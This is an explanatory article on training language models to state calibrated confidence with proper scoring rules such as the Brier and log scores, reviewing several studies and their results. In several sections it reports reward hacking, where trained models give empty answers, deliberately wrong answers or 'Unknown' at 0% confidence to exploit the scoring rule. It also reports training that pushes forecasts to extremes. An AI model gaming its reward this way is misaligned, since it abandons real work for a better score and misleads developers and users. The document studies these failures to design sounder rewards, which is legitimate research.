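In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of questions, this moves the model toward whatever scores best, including responses that exploit a loophole in the scoring rule. The students who forecast a simple game only partly exploited an improper score, but training can exploit one without any understanding of the rule, because the model only has to produce a better-scoring response by chance for the algorithm to reinforce it.

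Developers usually train reasoning models with a right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Adding a proper score rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Researchers can't easily measure a model's internal confidence, so they check honesty indirectly, by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

### One mark minus the Brier score

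In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question and then state their confidence $f$. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of $f$. A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.64. As before, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns $p^2$ on average from an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, so it should still give its most likely answer. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0.

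The reward for correct answers is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. These answers were all wrong, so the model got a perfect Brier score of 0.

For their main experiments they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that low confidence would often be justified. They trained another version on 15,000 math problems.

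| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | **63.0%** | 0.37 | **72.9%** | 0.26 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | **0.03** | 72.7% | **0.10** |

The right-or-wrong model gave almost full confidence to nearly every answer. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, so its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. The comparison is a little unfair, because this model had not been trained to state a confidence. But most of the improvement came from the combined reward. Asking the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered its calibration error to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

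If the model had always said 62%, its calibration error would have been even lower, but its Brier score would have been 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, so it had learned a little about which of its answers were right.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. On medical cases with more than one acceptable diagnosis, a model trained this way averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 when the single-answer model answered three times. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

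### When a deliberately wrong answer scores better

The log score is strictly proper, but it can't simply replace the Brier score in this reward. A correct answer would earn $1+\ln f$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-f)$, so an honest model would expect

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The table shows the expected score for a model's best answer, with its confidence reported honestly, under three versions of the reward. Where that figure is negative, the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which still earns 0.

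| Chance that the best answer is correct | Brier score | Brier score, counted twice | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the log score, honesty gives the higher reward only above about 65% confidence, because a model that states low confidence gets a lower reward when its answer is right than when it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the reward is −1.30 for a correct answer and −0.11 for a wrong one.

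Damani and colleagues proved that the mark for a correct answer must be at least as large as this extra penalty for being right at every stated confidence. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is $(1-f)^2-f^2=1-2f$, which never exceeds 1, so one mark is enough. For the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches 0, so no finite mark is enough.

They confirmed this with a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer "−1", which was never correct. Trained with the log score, it answered "−1" with 0% confidence almost every time and got nothing right. Trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The log version didn't fail this way on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%.

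In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the failure on realistic questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows its accuracy on questions of different difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 62.7% | **42.5%** | **21.0%** |
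| With the Brier score | **63.2%** | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With the Brier score, counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The log version lost about two thirds of its correct answers on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, as expected if the model stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right. Sometimes it replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Some users would prefer that to a guess, but the developer never chose a threshold of 65%, and a model that stops attempting questions also stops learning to answer them. On a set of difficult math problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy problems that the right-or-wrong model solved 53% of the time.

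The log score can still work if it is given less weight. When Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about a fifth, accuracy returned to 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%. A correct answer then earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 0.5%, and they suggest limiting stated confidence to that range to remove the remaining loophole.

Even a reward without loopholes can reduce accuracy. Another of their rewards met every theoretical condition, but accuracy on the easy mathematics problems fell from 53% to 33%. That reward gives very little for an answer that is probably wrong (0.09 at a 40% chance of being right, compared with 0.16 under the Brier version), which may have been too weak an incentive for the model to learn to solve the problems.

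### Five proper scores on real events

A model that forecasts a fixed event can't choose an easier answer, so this loophole disappears. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, under five strictly proper scores. The 7,076 training questions were about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date, and came with summaries of articles published before the forecast. The test used 965 other questions, 28.5% of which turned out "yes".

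| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | **0.165** | **−0.513** | 0.043 |
| Brier | **0.165** | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta family, α = 2, β = 8 | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta family, α = β = 8 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| Always 28.5% (calculated) | 0.204 | −0.598 | **0** |

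The original model's Brier score was 0.018 better than the constant guess, and training with the log and Brier rewards roughly doubled that margin to 0.039. Turtel and colleagues estimate that more than half of this improvement came from correcting a systematic bias. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original. Lowering the original model's forecasts by a fixed rule might have achieved part of the gain, but Turtel and colleagues don't report testing this.

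Most of the differences between the rewards are too small to interpret, because the main comparison used only one training run for each. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times, the average Brier score was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, so the order reversed. Brier scores from runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.005, more than the gap between any two of the first four rewards in the table. The log reward's average calibration error was still lower, at 0.043 against 0.066.

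The last beta score is strictly proper, but it gives a threshold of 10% less than a thousandth of the weight it gives 50%. It therefore barely rewards a model for distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% chance, even though many of these events were unlikely. That may explain why the calibration of the model trained on it hardly improved, but it is hard to be sure from one run.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company presumably has an interest in showing that this kind of training works.

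### How dividing by the spread undoes a proper score

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training algorithm, scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a proper score behave like an improper one.

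Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts, 80% and 90%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, the signal after the division depends only on which reward was higher. The table shows the signal for the 90% forecast under the log score.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
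| Average subtracted | +0.06 | −0.35 | **−0.06** |
| Also divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | **+0.40** |

Before the division, training favours 80%, which is closer to the truth. Afterwards it favours 90%, because scoring slightly better now counts as much as scoring much worse. Absolute error has the same fault.

Larger groups have the problem too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that with very large groups, training aims at a distorted probability for each outcome $k$,

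$$\tilde q_k\propto\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. (This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) If the forecasts cluster around a true probability of 70%, a strictly proper score varies about 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The target then becomes $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the target is 93%, and then 97%.

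Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a very simple model with the log score on artificial yes-or-no questions from 20 categories, each with its own probability. With the division, the forecasts went to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed, depending on whether the true probability was below or above 50%. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

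| | Artificial questions: calibration error | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the spread | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| Not divided | **0.002** | **0.036** | 68% |

Accuracy barely differs, so a developer who checked only whether forecasts were on the correct side of 50% would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news and forecast events. Dividing by the spread made its probabilities too extreme under both the Brier and log rewards, but it picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before. They note that with more than two outcomes, the distortion could also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

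Damani, Tan, Turtel and their colleagues all left out the division in their experiments. Turtel and colleagues also dropped a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, because with that penalty the best response would be a compromise between an honest forecast and the original model's tendencies. Clipping, which limits extreme confidences, does less damage. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains only the stated confidence with a log score, uses clipping to avoid infinite penalties.

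### Has anyone trained a model on absolute error?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model's stated probabilities on the absolute error of single outcomes and compares the results with those of a proper score. Such training would probably lead to extreme forecasts like the 1% and 99% in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, though their reward was a log score that the algorithm had distorted.

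A right-or-wrong reward can act as a linear score. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each option in a list. If training draws an option from those probabilities and gives a reward of 1 when it is correct, the expected reward is the probability on the correct option. The model then does best by putting all its probability on the option it considers most likely. Subtracting the drawn option's probability from the reward corrects this by making training optimise the Brier score.

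When the correct options are known, a developer can also calculate a proper score directly from all the stated probabilities, without sampling. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues prefer this method in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) because it has the same best outcome and less random noise. The two methods performed similarly for *SanSi*, with accuracy within a point in each of three runs. Reinforcement learning had slightly lower calibration errors, between 0.064 and 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for direct calculation.

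*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. Tan and colleagues describe Ma and colleagues' reward as the negative absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and point out that it isn't proper. But the smoothing may matter a great deal. Suppose the measure is the share of correct answers among eight attempts, each with a 70% chance of being correct. The median is six out of eight, so the best report is 75%, whereas for a single attempt it would be 100%. Absolute error does little harm when the outcome being scored is already a decent estimate of the probability. Ma and colleagues report better calibration than the other methods they tried, with no loss of accuracy, but this doesn't show that absolute error would work on single right-or-wrong outcomes.

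*REHEARSE* (2025) compares a linear score with the log score, but apparently by putting earlier scored answers in the prompt, without changing the model. Its linear score is $f-1/k$ for a correct answer and the negative of that for a wrong one, where $f$ is the stated confidence and $k$ is the number of options. The paper calls this score strictly proper, but if the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score is $(2p-1)(f-1/k)$, which rewards exaggeration like any other linear score. Calibration error was only 0.011 lower on average with the log score. This small difference is weak evidence that a linear score would be safe in training, because a model that reads a few scores has far less opportunity to learn to exaggerate than one that is adjusted thousands of times.

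### Does the confidence hold up on new kinds of question?

A proper score rewards honest confidence on the training questions. The evidence so far is mixed on whether models trained this way also report honest confidence on other subjects.

Damani and colleagues tested their models on datasets that they hadn't used in training, including trivia, science and common-sense questions. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests after training on HotpotQA with a different method. It calculates the expected Brier score directly from the probability that the model gives to every confidence from 0 to 100, so training doesn't depend on which confidences the model happens to produce. The table shows calibration errors before and after training. The figures for new questions under direct training are averages over four datasets.

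| Method and model | Same kind of question | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B (HotpotQA) | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| Combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B (maths) | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Combined reward, OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Combined reward, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.23 | 0.28 → 0.17 |
| Direct training, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
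| Direct training, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Direct training, Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

Training on a proper score reduced the error in every row, typically by about half on new questions. But an error of 0.21 is still large, equivalent to a model's stated confidence being 80% when it is right 59% of the time. Right-or-wrong training instead raised the error on new questions from 0.40 to 0.46 for the HotpotQA model.

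Calibration results averaged over several datasets are more reliable than results on any one of them. On a common-sense test where every method was right about 90% of the time, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because its stated confidence is always between 85% and 100%. Its confidence would have been just as high on a test where it was usually wrong.

Qwen3-8B improved least on the kind of question it was trained on, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Before training, such a model nearly always states one of a few high confidences. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model states during training, so low ones are rarely reinforced even when they would score better. After training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B's calibration error had fallen, but its confidences were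 still bunched on a few values and poorly matched to the difficulty of the questions.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences were consistent. They asked the same question repeatedly and added up the confidence given to each different answer. The total shouldn't exceed 100% when only one answer can be correct. Totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new datasets, though less so than after right-or-wrong training.

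Forecasting skill seems to carry over between sets of questions more easily, perhaps because the task stays the same. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Its Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on later Polymarket events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on questions from a different benchmark, FutureX. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.680 on the FutureX questions.

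To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Switching either model from the articles the original had found to those the trained model had found improved its score by only about 0.015. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, which is what a proper score rewards most directly.
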